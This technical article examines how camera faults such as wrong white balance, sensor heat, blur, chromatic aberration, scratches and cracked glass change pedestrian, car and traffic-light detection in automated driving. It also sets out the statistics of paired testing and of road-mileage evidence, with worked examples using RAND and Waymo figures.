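| Red (200, 40, 30) | 4°, red | 354°, red | 5°, red |
| Yellow (150, 130, 20) | 51°, yellow | 79°, yellow | 30°, red |
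| Green (20, 180, 140) | 165°, green | 195°, no match | 145°, green |

The red light is still labeled red under both errors. The error from the blue wall causes the yellow light to be labeled red, which would make the car brake unnecessarily, and the error from the orange wall leaves the green light with no label. The calculation omits the ISP's later stages and uses fixed limits, where a driving system would normally use a neural network.

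A network can make more dangerous mistakes. In simulations by Tian and colleagues, a light red tint made a driving system classify green traffic lights as red, and a light yellow tint made it classify yellow lights as green and drive on. The system also had a lidar, but lidar does not measure colour.

Position is a second clue to which light is on, because red is normally at the top or on the left. *TigAug* (2025), a method for creating test images of traffic lights, flips the traffic light when it turns a red light green, so that the lit lamp is in the right place for its new colour. Such images are realistic, but they cannot show whether a detector relies on colour or position, because the two always agree. A white balance test has to change the colour without moving the lit lamp. It should include single-lamp signals, and night scenes in which the housing is invisible, because position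 does not help there.

#### Training a network to ignore colour

Training on randomly coloured images makes a network less sensitive to tints, but may also make it worse at telling colours apart. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) tested this with a robot arm that had to choose between red and pink objects. Simple colour changes during training lowered its success rate from 65% to 50%, and in three-quarters of the failures the arm picked up the object of the wrong colour. ChromaGuard, a training method developed for the study, reached 82.5%. If each figure comes from 40 trials, the drop from 65% to 50% amounts to only six trials and could be due to chance.

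*Improving the color accuracy of lighting estimation models* (2025) found a similar pattern in networks that estimate the lighting of a scene. Training on altered colours made the colour estimates worse, while correcting each image's white balance before passing it to the network worked best. Both studies are about other tasks, but they suggest that a pedestrian detector can reasonably be trained on varied colours, while a traffic-light classifier needs accurate white balance correction.

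That correction can use a nearby object whose colour is known. *Uncertainty-Aware Decomposed Hybrid Networks* (2025) estimates the light on a traffic sign from the sign's own white areas, so an orange wall beside the sign does not distort the estimate. It also calculates how reliable the colour is, because reliability drops where the three colour channels are almost equal. Traffic lights have no white area and produce their own light, so the method does not apply to them directly.

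### Raw images and ISPs tuned for detection

Another option is to give the detector the raw image, which removes the white balance step and its errors. It also preserves fine differences in brightness that tone mapping would merge. But the raw values still depend on the colour of the light, so the network has to learn that a white van looks orange under a sodium lamp, and its training has to include many kinds of light.

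A raw detector also depends more closely on the sensor. *Overview and Empirical Analysis of ISP Parameter Tuning for Visual Perception* describes earlier work in which researchers trained two detectors on raw, partly processed and finished colour images. A detector trained on one type did not perform equally well with other camera settings, and they concluded that it is best to design the camera and the network together. Designing them together becomes expensive when a carmaker changes its sensor supplier, because large collections of labelled driving images mostly contain finished colour images.

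*RAWild* (2026) tries to make detection on raw images work across sensors. It converts images to resemble another camera's output, with that camera's colour response and a random precision of 10 to 16 bits per value. If this works well enough, a carmaker could change sensors without recording and labelling everything again. The carmaker would still need real images from the new sensor to check the result, because the converted images include only the sensor differences that someone chose to simulate.

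A less drastic option is to keep the ISP but tune it for the detector instead of for human viewers. *AdaptiveISP* (2024) learns which processing steps, including white balance, and which settings to use for each image. Its published examples show fewer missed and false detections than competing methods, although they may not be representative. Settings chosen separately for each image could also be wrong in a rare scene, as automatic white balance can be, so the camera should save them with the image.

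Both options can make the images harder for people to use. A raw image looks dark and green, and an ISP tuned for detection may produce unnatural colours. Engineers investigating a missed pedestrian and drivers using the same camera to park still need an ordinary picture, so some cars will have to process each image twice. An engineer who sees only the ordinary picture may not see the error that affected the detector.

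## Measuring the effect on detection

Noise, blur and colour errors affect safety only if they change the detector's output. In most published experiments, researchers digitally alter driving images and run detectors on them. Some alterations greatly reduce detection accuracy, while others have little effect. But the results are mostly averages over hundreds of images, which a rare missed object barely changes. Detectors output only objects that score above a threshold, so a very small change in the image can make such misses much more frequent.

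### How a small drop in score removes a pedestrian

Suppose a pedestrian's confidence score averages 0.62 through a healthy camera and varies from frame to frame with a standard deviation of 0.03. The detection threshold is 0.50, four standard deviations below the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance of a miss in any one frame is

$$P(\text{miss}) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.50 - 0.62}{0.03}\right) = \Phi(-4) \approx 0.00003$$

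Φ is the share of a normal distribution below the given number of standard deviations. The detector therefore misses this pedestrian in about 3 of every 100,000 frames.

If the camera heats up and the average score falls by 0.04, to 0.58, the threshold is only 2.67 standard deviations below the new average. The chance of a miss rises to about 4 in 1,000. This small drop in the average score makes the detector miss the pedestrian roughly 120 times as often.

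The same drop has very different effects on other pedestrians:

| Average score before the drop | Missed frames before | Missed frames after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | practically none | practically none |
| 0.62 | 0.003% | 0.4% |
| 0.56 | 2.3% | 25% |
| 0.52 | 25% | 75% |

The imperfection is harmless for a clearly visible pedestrian. The pedestrian at 0.62 is the difficult case, because a test using a camera without the imperfection would almost certainly count them as safely detected.

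Noise can also make the scores more variable without lowering their average. If the average stays at 0.62 but the standard deviation grows from 0.03 to 0.04, the detector misses the pedestrian about 43 times as often, and an engineer who compares only average scores would see no change.

AP may not change either, because it depends only on how the detector's scores rank its candidates. If an imperfection lowers every score by 0.04, for real pedestrians and false alarms alike, the ranking and AP stay the same. A car with a fixed threshold would still be 120 times as likely to miss the pedestrian at 0.62.

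These figures show how steep the effect can be, but they don't predict the miss rate of a real detector. Real scores often have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the original 3 in 100,000 may well be too low.

A lower score can also delay a detection. Scores usually rise as the car approaches and the pedestrian fills more pixels. If the score rises by 0.01 per metre near the threshold, a loss of 0.04 delays the detection by 4 metres, or about 0.3 seconds at 50 km/h.

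### Why misses come in runs

A tracker can bridge a single missed frame, so the danger depends on how many misses occur in a row. At an average score of 0.58, the chance of missing five given consecutive frames would be about 1 in 1.2 trillion if misses were independent between frames.

In practice they are not, because misses often share a cause that lasts, such as the pedestrian's coat or the camera's temperature. The chance of a run depends on how much of the variation in score comes from these lasting influences:

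| Share of the score's variance that persists | Five misses in a row, average 0.62 | Five misses in a row, average 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 in 10²³ | 1 in 1.2 trillion |
| Half | 1 in 440 million | 1 in 80,000 |
| All | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 260 |

If half the variance in the score persists from frame to frame, five misses in a row are about 15 million times as likely at the lower score as they would be if frames were independent. The 0.04 drop in score then makes such runs more than 5,000 times as likely as before, while single misses become 120 times as likely. An engineer can estimate the persistent share of the variance from recordings by tracking the same pedestrian's score across frames, after removing the gradual rise that occurs as the pedestrian gets closer.

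A hot pixel or a scratch stays in one place in the image. A moving pedestrian who is in no danger will often soon move out from behind it. But if a car and a pedestrian are on a collision course, each moving in a straight line at constant speed, the pedestrian stays in nearly the same direction from the car. A scratch that covers them at 50 metres may still cover part of them at 20 metres, though a smaller share because they appear larger.

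### Six detectors on altered images

Ceccarelli and Secci ran the broadest test of camera failures on detectors. They took images from KITTI, a public collection recorded from a car driving around Karlsruhe, and altered them in 130 ways. They ran four single-camera detectors on 480 images and two stereo detectors on 500 image pairs, altering only one image in each pair. All their AP figures are for cars, and a detection counted only if its box overlapped the marked box by at least 70%. On clean images, the six detectors scored between 86% and 90%.

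Average precision (AP) fell steadily as random noise increased across ten levels. Banding had little effect, lowering AP from 88% to 84% in the worst case. Dead pixels had equally little effect, even with 500 of them or with black lines across the image.

Other alterations reduced detection far more. With a strong blur, no detector exceeded 60%, although a person could still make out the cars. Lens flare lowered the single-camera detectors' scores by 27 to 32 percentage points. The stereo detectors lost at most 13 points, probably because only one of their two images had flare.

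Leaving out the correction for chromatic aberration was also very damaging. Chromatic aberration puts coloured fringes around objects because a lens bends each colour slightly differently. Even the mildest version reduced the single-camera detectors to between 23% and 56%. AP can combine finding a car with judging its position and size, but the flaw affected these two tasks differently in DSGN, a stereo detector. DSGN still found many of the cars, scoring 58% for boxes in the image. It scored only 1% for boxes in three-dimensional space because it misjudged the cars' position or size, probably as a result of the two images no longer matching.

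Across 16 scratch patterns, the single-camera detectors averaged between 82% and 87%, close to their clean scores. But the worst pattern lowered the score of one of them, ResNet50, from 88% to 60%. A carmaker that tested only one or two scratched lenses would probably conclude that scratches are harmless.

The results for noise and dead pixels do not apply directly to a hot or ageing camera. Ceccarelli and Secci added equally strong noise across the finished image, whereas dark current mainly affects dark objects and passes through the ISP before the image is finished. There is also no conversion from their noise levels to electrons or degrees.

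The dead pixels in the test were black, but the pixels that fail in an ageing sensor are usually too bright. They were also inserted after demosaicing, so the defects did not spread to neighbouring pixels. On the other hand, 500 pixels are about 0.1% of a KITTI image, more than 30 times the share in the ten-year extrapolation for an 8-megapixel sensor. The test is good evidence that scattered defects rarely matter to car detection, but much weaker evidence about a bright spot on a distant pedestrian.

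#### Changes that come from the test itself

Clean images did not always give the best score. A slight blur raised DSGN's AP from 89.7% to 91.8%, and a black vertical line down the middle of the image raised the other stereo detector's three-dimensional AP from 58% to 63%. A black line is unlikely to help a detector in general, so the second gain indicates how much AP can change without any real improvement in detection. A difference of one or two points on a few hundred images is therefore weak evidence that an imperfection affects detection.

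Some of the worst results may also reflect the file format. To simulate missing demosaicing, Ceccarelli and Secci produced an image with twice the width and height of the original. One stereo detector still scored 89%, four detectors scored 0%, and DSGN stopped with an error. Ceccarelli and Secci attribute this to the image size. Removing the colour reduced most detectors to below 10%, and one failed to run at all, which suggests the format may have contributed there too. An engineer should check that the detector can read an unaltered image in the same format before blaming a camera fault for a score near zero.

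### From detection to driving

A lower AP does not necessarily cause a crash, so Ceccarelli and Secci also tested how camera failures affect driving. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, where a trained agent steered a car using one front camera and the car's speed. The agent drove 150 runs with clean images and repeated them with each of 17 alterations, for a total of 2,700 runs. The 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians started in the same positions each time a run was repeated.

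The agent had 4 collisions with clean images, 5 with a single black pixel and 6 with banding. These differences could easily be due to chance. Strong blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens were among the worst alterations, although the agent's training had included blurred and noisy images. Most collisions occurred in turns, while the agent usually still avoided a vehicle directly ahead.

The results for 200 dead pixels are harder to interpret. Ceccarelli and Secci describe the agent as robust to them, but later cite the collisions in the same test as evidence that camera failures with small visual effects matter. The simulated camera had only about 61,000 pixels, so 200 dead ones were 0.3% of the image.

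The agent completed some straight-road runs with a black image, because it drove straight ahead and nothing was in the way. A completed run therefore does not show that the camera was usable. In other runs, the agent stopped for another vehicle and never set off again, which counted as a failure although it had detected the obstacle.

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, also compared image analysis with driving. They found 38 types of image alteration in the literature and tested 32 on two systems, leaving out those that made the road scene invalid or took too long to compute. SegFormer classified every pixel of computer-generated street images, while DAVE-2 kept a car in its lane and controlled its speed in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. For each alteration, DAVE-2 drove ten roads at each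 of five strengths, or 50 runs per simulator.

| Alteration | SegFormer, average IoU | Runs completed, Udacity | Runs completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Scattered bright or dark pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 0.57 | 96% | 100% |
| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Increased saturation | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
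| Swapped, inverted or averaged colour channels | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |

A perception score such as intersection over union (IoU) can predict driving poorly. The scattered-pixel alteration and one that blended parts of the image together did the most damage to SegFormer, yet DAVE-2 completed nearly all its runs with scattered pixels. Changing the contrast left SegFormer unaffected but stopped DAVE-2 from completing almost half its runs in Donkey Car.

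SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks with different tasks, so good results for one do not show that the other is reliable. The simulator also affects the results. With altered colour channels, DAVE-2 completed 24% of its runs in one simulator and 82% in the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues think differences in how the simulated cars move are a likely reason for the gap.

Driving was often worse in completed runs too. In Donkey Car, Gaussian noise prevented only one of the 50 runs from finishing, but it raised the car's jitter in the completed runs from 2.5% to 9.4%. Jitter measures how quickly the car's distance from the lane centre changes.

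To set the strengths, the researchers increased each alteration until they could no longer understand the scene. They took the level just before that as the maximum and divided the range into five steps. This makes the strengths of different alterations roughly comparable for a human viewer, but it does not link them to a sensor temperature or a camera's age. The researchers acknowledge that simulation cannot fully reproduce hardware-specific noise and physical degradation. The white balance alteration had no effect on SegFormer, but it adjusts the colours to correct white areas, so it does not test the wrong estimates described earlier.

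Both systems were also retrained with altered images. SegFormer's average IoU on clean images rose from 0.66 to 0.72. DAVE-2 failed on three clean test roads instead of five, but its jitter rose from 2.3% to 5.2%. The retraining used new scenes and roads as well as new alterations, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. A fairer comparison would be with a second copy of each system, retrained on the same scenes and roads without the alterations.

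### A crack over part of the image

A crack affects only the objects behind it, unlike noise, which affects the whole image. An average over all objects would therefore understate the harm to the objects behind the crack. In *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras* (2026), Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari counted only objects in the cracked region.

The researchers collected 65 pictures of broken glass from a stock-image website and expanded the set to 10,000 by shifting, flipping and cropping. They also simulated 10,000 cracks by calculating how stress spreads from the point of impact through a sheet of glass. Because the glass is much closer to the camera than the road is, they blurred the cracks before laying them over the images. AP for objects behind the cracks, with a required overlap of 50%, was as follows (BDD100K is another public collection of driving images):

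| Images and class | Clean | Pictures of real cracks | Simulated cracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, pedestrians | 25.6% | 69.7% | 17.8% |
| KITTI, cars | 59.0% | 50.7% | 57.7% |
| KITTI, trucks | 12.4% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| BDD100K, pedestrians | 66.5% | 54.3% | 26.0% |
| BDD100K, cars | 80.4% | 70.1% | 56.8% |
| BDD100K, trucks | 62.0% | 52.8% | 52.0% |

Simulated cracks cut pedestrian AP on BDD100K by 40 points and truck AP by only 10. Pedestrians are narrower than trucks, so a crack of a given width covers a larger fraction of them. On KITTI, however, trucks lost the largest share of their AP. Prabhakar and colleagues tested the two datasets with different detectors.

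The rise in pedestrian AP from 25.6% to 69.7% is hard to believe. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that a crack can add a clear edge that helps the detector. They saw something similar in a video recorded beside a coin-sized crack in a windscreen. The detector's confidence score for a car was 0.92 in an image with the crack and 0.75 in another without it. In other frames of the video, the detector missed a vehicle or reported one that was not there.

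An edge may well help occasionally, but it is unlikely to have almost tripled AP. It seems more likely that the scores were computed on different objects. Real and simulated cracks cover different parts of the image, and therefore different pedestrians, but each class has only one clean score, so at least one of the two comparisons with that score must involve different objects. A few easily visible pedestrians behind the real cracks could have raised the result.

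Prabhakar and colleagues also conclude that the cracks cause no significant shift in the overall distribution of images. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases the more they differ. The value was 0.36 between simulated and real crack patterns, compared with 2.434 between KITTI and photographs of cats. This supports the realism of the simulation, but it is weaker evidence about how much a crack changes a camera's images, because they list no comparison between clean and cracked versions of the same collection.

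Their conclusion is still plausible because a crack covers only part of the image. A small shift in the overall distribution therefore does not show that detection is safe.

### When small problems coincide

Many imperfections are harmless on their own, but the threshold makes their combinations worse than their separate effects suggest. In the example with an average score of 0.62, a hot sensor that lowers the score by 0.04 raises the share of missed frames to 0.4%. A slight blur that lowers the score by the same amount has the same effect. If both occur and their effects on the score add up, the average falls to 0.54 and the detector misses the pedestrian in 9% of frames, about 12 times the sum of the two separate miss rates.

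Ceccarelli and Secci's results for chromatic aberration include one such combination. Adding blur to the milder colour fringes reduced ResNet50 from 56% to 18% and FastBox from 23% to 10%, but left DSGN at about 58% or 59%. The experiment does not establish how much the same blur would reduce these figures by itself, so we cannot tell whether the two effects interact or simply add up.

The best recent demonstration of combined effects concerns conditions outside the camera. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested stop sign detection in fog, rain and low light, with objects partly hiding the sign or with the sign itself altered. They did not test camera faults, so their results don't directly show how heat or ageing affects detection, but their method would work for both.

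They simulated a car approaching the sign at 30 miles per hour and averaged the confidence scores of five detectors at each distance. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, roughly the distance it needs to stop on a dry road, and then stay above 0.75.

In clear weather with nothing in the way, the score passed this test easily. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign, the score did not reach 0.75 until about 13 metres away. At night in heavy rain, with the same ambulance, it rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 three metres later and reached 0.75 only at about 12.5 metres. With heavy rain, fog, low sun and a tree in front of the sign, the score passed 0.75 at 19.55 metres, then dropped and became stable only at about 8 metres.

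An engineer testing a hot camera could measure the same distance using the scores and threshold of the car's own detector. This distance is easier to connect to safety than AP because it shows whether the detection comes early enough to brake. The measurement can also reveal a detection that appears and then disappears. Averaging the scores of five detectors suits a study of detectors in general, but the average can stay high even when one of them misses the sign.

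### Testing in pairs

Comparing the same scene with and without the imperfection is worth the effort because images vary far more from one pedestrian to another than between a hot camera and a cool one. Using the same scene removes most of the variation between pedestrians, provided the detector and its threshold also stay the same.

Suppose an engineer tests 10,000 pedestrians, one image pair each, and gets the following counts:

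| | Found with the imperfection | Missed with the imperfection |
|---|---|---|
| **Found without it** | 9,640 | 60 |
| **Missed without it** | 20 | 280 |

The detector misses 300 pedestrians without the imperfection and 340 with it. If these totals came from two separate groups of 10,000 pedestrians, the difference of 40 would have a standard error of about 25 and could be due to chance. A paired test uses only the 80 pedestrians whose results differ with and without the imperfection. This reduces the standard error to √80, or about 9, so a difference of 40 is strong evidence that the imperfection harms detection. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, is based on this idea.

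The engineer should look at each of the 60 new misses, because they may share a cause, such as a position in one corner of the image. The report should also include the 20 pedestrians detected only with the imperfection, because the net difference of 40 doesn't show that the imperfection changed the result for 80 people.

Some of these changes would occur without any imperfection, because two images taken a moment apart contain different random noise. To measure this, the engineer needs control pairs, each made up of two images of the same scene from the healthy camera. If the detector misses 20 pedestrians only in the first image of the control pairs and another 20 only in the second, about 40 of the 60 new misses are probably due to the imperfection.

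#### Making the pairs

The cheapest method is to alter recorded images. The engineer takes raw images from a cool, new camera, adds the dark signal, hot pixels and blur measured on a hot or old one, and runs both versions through the car's real ISP. Each pair shows exactly the same scene, and the comparison includes any noise reduction or defective-pixel correction that would help or harm the detector on the road. The method omits any effect that the engineer did not measure or model.

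Real pairs do not have this limitation, but they are harder to match. Two cameras side by side have slightly different views, so the engineer should swap their positions halfway through the test. The cameras must also expose at the same moment, because a walking pedestrian changes shape from frame to frame. To test the effect of heat, the engineer can photograph a dummy in a fixed scene with the same camera at 25 °C and again at 85 °C, provided the lighting stays constant. A few hundred real pairs are enough to check whether the digital alteration changes the scores by about the right amount.

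In a driving simulation, the engineer can start a run with the faulty camera and a run with a fault-free one in the same traffic, as Ceccarelli and Secci did. But once the faulty camera makes the car brake or steer differently, the two cameras no longer record the same scene, so the engineer can compare only whole runs, such as whether each one ended in a collision. Replaying one recorded drive through both versions of the camera lets the engineer compare detections frame by frame, but the car cannot react to them.

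### What to report besides AP

**Misses by class and distance.** Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 pedestrians are more than 60 metres away, and an imperfection raises the misses among them from 100 to 150. Overall recall falls by only 0.5 percentage points, but recall for distant pedestrians falls by 10 points. An evaluation should also report results separately for dark and light clothing, and for the edges and centre of the image, because dark current, blur and cracks don't affect them equally. It should count misses at the threshold the car uses.

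Sixty missed frames may belong to 60 pedestrians, each missed once, or to two pedestrians, each missed for 30 consecutive frames. The single misses hardly matter, but at 30 frames per second and 50 km/h, the car travels about 14 metres during each 30-frame run. The report should give the longest run of missed frames for each pedestrian and the car's distance from them when it began. All the frames of one pedestrian count as a single encounter in the statistics, because treating them as independent would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

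**Box errors and false alarms.** A detector may find a pedestrian but draw the box in the wrong place. With a strict overlap requirement, AP counts this as a miss, although the car may still brake. The report should therefore list objects with no box separately from those with a poorly placed one. It should also give the number of false alarms, since noise can create candidate detections as well as suppress them, and a carmaker might respond to false alarms by raising the confidence threshold.

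**Change in confidence score.** The detector should save candidates below the threshold so that the engineer can compare scores even when neither image produces a miss. If the score falls by 0.04 on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, 100 independent pairs are enough to measure the average drop to within about 0.01. At a miss rate of 4 in 1,000, the same pairs would most likely contain no misses. The drop is an early warning, but it doesn't give the miss rate, which depends on the few pedestrians with the lowest scores and takes far more encounters to measure directly.

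## Working out what road testing can show

An engineer can estimate how often a hot or ageing camera misses pedestrians by driving with it on public roads and counting the misses. If misses are rare, the count will usually be zero. Even after 3 million miles without a miss, the true rate could still be one per million miles. At that rate, a fleet of a million cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year would miss 10,000 pedestrians a year.

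### The rule of three

Suppose a car misses pedestrians at an average rate of F per mile, and every mile carries the same small risk. The chance of driving n miles without a miss is

$$(1 - F)^n \approx e^{-nF}$$

The higher F is, the luckier the car must have been to get through n miles. The usual convention is to rule out any F for which the chance of a clean record is below 5%. The highest rate that remains is the one for which

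$$e^{-nF} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad nF = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3 \quad \text{and} \quad F \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n failure-free miles is about 3/n. This means that a car with a higher rate would complete those n miles without a failure less than 5% of the time, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, is the well-known early use of this calculation for automated driving. It calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have no higher a death rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per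 hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Kalra and Paddock call this a lower bound, because real cars will have some failures. To estimate the same death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until it had caused about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. They conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before a car goes on sale.

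Waymo's crash data show no crashes with serious injuries in 67.1 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.045 such crashes per million miles, well below the 0.15 that Waymo calculates for human drivers there. In Atlanta, its cars also had none, but in only 8.6 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.35, above the 0.22 for human drivers. Waymo lists both cities as a 100% reduction, but the Atlanta record on its own is too short to show that the cars have fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

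### One miss in 50 million miles

Some made-up figures for the hot camera show how quickly the mileage grows. Suppose the camera is hot in 2% of miles and the light is difficult in 1%. A pedestrian in dark clothes crosses in front of the car once per 1,000 miles, and when the camera is hot and the light is difficult, the detector misses one in ten of them. If these conditions are independent, the number of misses per mile is

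$$0.02 \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} = 2 \times 10^{-8}$$

That is one miss per 50 million miles. To support a claim that such misses are no more frequent, the carmaker needs 3/(2 × 10⁻⁸), or 150 million, miles without a failure. The 100 cars in the RAND calculation would take almost seven years to drive that far. Waymo, which reports driving over 4 million miles a week, would take about nine months.

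The carmaker would probably fail this test even if its claim were true. At exactly one miss per 50 million miles, it should expect three misses in 150 million miles and would have a 5% chance of none. To have a 90% chance of no misses, its cars would need a true rate of about one miss per 1.4 billion miles. Allowing for one miss would raise the total test distance to 237 million miles, and allowing for two would raise it to 315 million. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 4.8 billion miles.

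All of these miles have to come from the same system. If the carmaker changes the detector or the camera halfway through, the earlier miles were driven with a system it no longer sells. They may still be relevant, but the rule of three doesn't measure how relevant they are.

### When the conditions are linked

The example assumes that the camera is just as likely to be hot in difficult light as at any other time. In reality, both depend on the sun. The following table shows what happens when the overlap changes and all the other figures stay the same:

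| Share of difficult-light miles with a hot camera | Average distance between misses | Distance for a 95% chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 million miles | 1.5 billion miles |
| 2% (independent) | 50 million miles | 150 million miles |
| 20% | 5 million miles | 15 million miles |
| 100% | 1 million miles | 3 million miles |

If the difficult light is mostly low evening sun after hot afternoons, the camera will often still be hot, and the true rate of misses may be ten times the estimate or more. If it is mostly darkness on winter nights, the camera will nearly always be cool, and misses will be much rarer. The higher rate would be worse for pedestrians, but it would also make the problem easier for a test fleet to discover.

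The engineer can find out which row applies without observing any misses, by logging sensor temperature and light level during ordinary driving. This takes far fewer miles because the conditions are much more common than the failures. The other figures may be linked too. For example, dark clothes may be more common in winter, when cameras are cooler.

Misses can also cluster. Suppose they come in groups of five, because a camera that misses one pedestrian on a hot evening tends to miss others before it cools. The average is still one miss per 50 million miles, but the groups are on average 250 million miles apart. The chance of no misses in 150 million miles is then 55% instead of 5%, and the carmaker needs 750 million miles to support the same claim. The rule of three overstates the evidence when failures cluster, whether by evening, street or car.

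### What more miles do not cure

The bound applies only to the cars, roads and conditions in the test. If a certain kind of miss occurs only with cameras more than eight years old, a fleet of three-year-old cars can drive a billion miles without that kind of miss. Test fleets are usually new, and professional staff can clean their lenses and replace damaged parts. But the average car on US roads is about 12 years old, and its owner may ignore a scratched windscreen.

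Even a large commercial fleet can have little variety in its hardware. Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet’s Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone* describes a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles, most of them Jaguar I-Paces. There appear to be no public figures on the age or upkeep of their cameras.

The range of routes and seasons is also narrow. All the miles in Waymo's crash statistics come from five metropolitan areas, which the company notes have no appreciable snowfall. About a third of the miles are from Phoenix, so the fleet has probably driven a lot in hot weather. But a commuter's car starts trips with a camera that has been heating up for hours while parked, and a robotaxi that works through the afternoon may rarely do so. The range is widening, as Waymo began service in Denver, Tampa and San Diego on 1 September 2026. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) puts Waymo's total at 13 metropolitan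 areas.

#### Missing logs and borrowed labels

When a test car misses a pedestrian, the engineer needs to know how the camera was working at the time. Raw images are the best evidence, but an 8-megapixel camera that records 12 bits per pixel at 30 frames per second produces 360 megabytes per second, or about 1.3 terabytes per hour. A car with several cameras cannot easily store all of that, so the test team may save only compressed colour images. In those, the ISP has smoothed the noise and changed the colours, and compression has removed more detail. If the log also lacks the sensor temperature, the engineer cannot tell whether the camera was hot or cool when the car missed the pedestrian.

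Some misses may not be counted. Finding them requires knowing where the pedestrians were, and the labels that record this often come from people or a larger neural network looking at the same camera's images. A pedestrian hidden by noise in the image may get no label, and the detector's failure to report that pedestrian is then scored as correct. If the labels include only one in five of the pedestrians that the detector missed, the 150 million miles become 750 million.

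In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai warns that a driving system without a strong separate critic is "grading its own homework". He is writing about driving behaviour, but the same applies to labels. Lidar, or a second camera that the engineer keeps cool and clean, can provide labels unaffected by the first camera's weaknesses. A cheaper check uses later frames. If the detector first reports a pedestrian 15 metres away, that person was probably also there at 40 metres, so an engineer can trace them back through earlier frames and count the misses. This does not work for pedestrians the detector never reports.

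#### Faults that disappear before the inspection

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of fault by how long they last. A permanent fault remains until someone repairs or replaces the part. A transient fault, such as a bit flipped by electromagnetic interference, is temporary and hard to reproduce. An intermittent fault returns at irregular intervals while the system otherwise works normally. Their example is an unstable lidar connection that fails only under certain thermal conditions.

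A camera connector could fail in the same way, losing contact for a few frames whenever the housing is above 80 °C. Suppose a driver reports that the car failed to react to a pedestrian, and a mechanic examines it the next morning at 20 °C. The camera passes every check, so the mechanic records no fault and returns the car. More miles will produce more such reports, but inspections will keep missing the fault unless the car has recorded the temperature and the dropped frames. High dark current causes the same problem, even in a sensor that meets its specification, because the current falls as soon as the camera cools.

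#### Good averages, bad driving

Large test programmes produce so much data that engineers have to summarise it, and rare misses can disappear in the summary. Nascimento and colleagues also criticise the usual metrics for measuring aggregate performance and hiding specific failures and their consequences. The same criticism applies to crash statistics. The safety researcher Phil Koopman argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

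Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, showed that perception can have a high score and still lead to unsafe driving. They tested two planners, the software that decides how the car should move, in five traffic situations in the CARLA simulator. First they hid one of the other cars from the planner for the whole run to see whether this caused a collision. If it did, they shortened the time it was hidden to find when the missing detections mattered. A random search then restored more of the detections and added small errors in position and direction. It kept a change only if the perception score rose and the planner still broke a driving rule.

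For both planners, the search found errors that scored very highly on common perception metrics but still made the car break the rules, for instance by colliding. This is partly because a tracker can bridge scattered misses but not a long run of them, as described earlier, and the usual scores do not distinguish between the two. The tracker in this study deleted an object after one second without a detection. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore also used a version of the score that penalized the longest unbroken run of misses.

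Their result proves that such errors can exist, but it doesn't measure how often a real detector makes them, because the search targeted the worst cases. The study also covered only errors in perceiving other cars, and its error model was based on a detector that combined a camera with lidar.

#### How many teams test sensors

In a December 2025 survey of people who test automated driving systems, only 27% of respondents said they test sensors. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the survey in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*. They collected 100 complete responses, recruiting some people through their own contacts and others by sending 5,200 emails to addresses from the code-sharing site GitHub.

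The figure is only a rough guide. Of the respondents, 59% worked at research institutes, and people who answer a 107-question survey may not be typical of the field. The discussion of sensor testing covers attacks such as jamming and spoofing but doesn't mention heat or ageing, so the share who test for camera imperfections could be even lower. Some carmakers may leave sensor tests to their suppliers, which would make a low figure less worrying, but a supplier can test only the camera. As the earlier requirement example showed, a camera can pass its test while the detector that uses its images fails.

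About 53% of the industry respondents focused on real-world testing, while 62% of the academics used simulation. The respondents closest to production therefore rely heavily on real-world testing, which is the weakest method for counting rare failures.

### Combinations that nobody modelled

There is good reason to test on the road, because engineers can simulate only the conditions someone has thought of, while a car on the road also meets combinations that nobody has listed. The 22 factors in the parameter diagram described earlier give about 81 million combinations, and no laboratory will test them all.

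Sanghi (2026), an engineer who works on perception for industrial autonomous vehicles, describes the problem in *Integration failures that only appear on real vehicles*. Vibration, heating and cooling, and the effects of past repairs act together on a vehicle but tend to come one at a time on a test bench. Replaying recorded data preserves only one order of events, and simulations usually have cleaner timing than a real car. A system that looked stable in replay may therefore brake late in its first week on the road. He also warns that a camera whose calibration has drifted slightly can keep producing plausible output while the safety margin shrinks.

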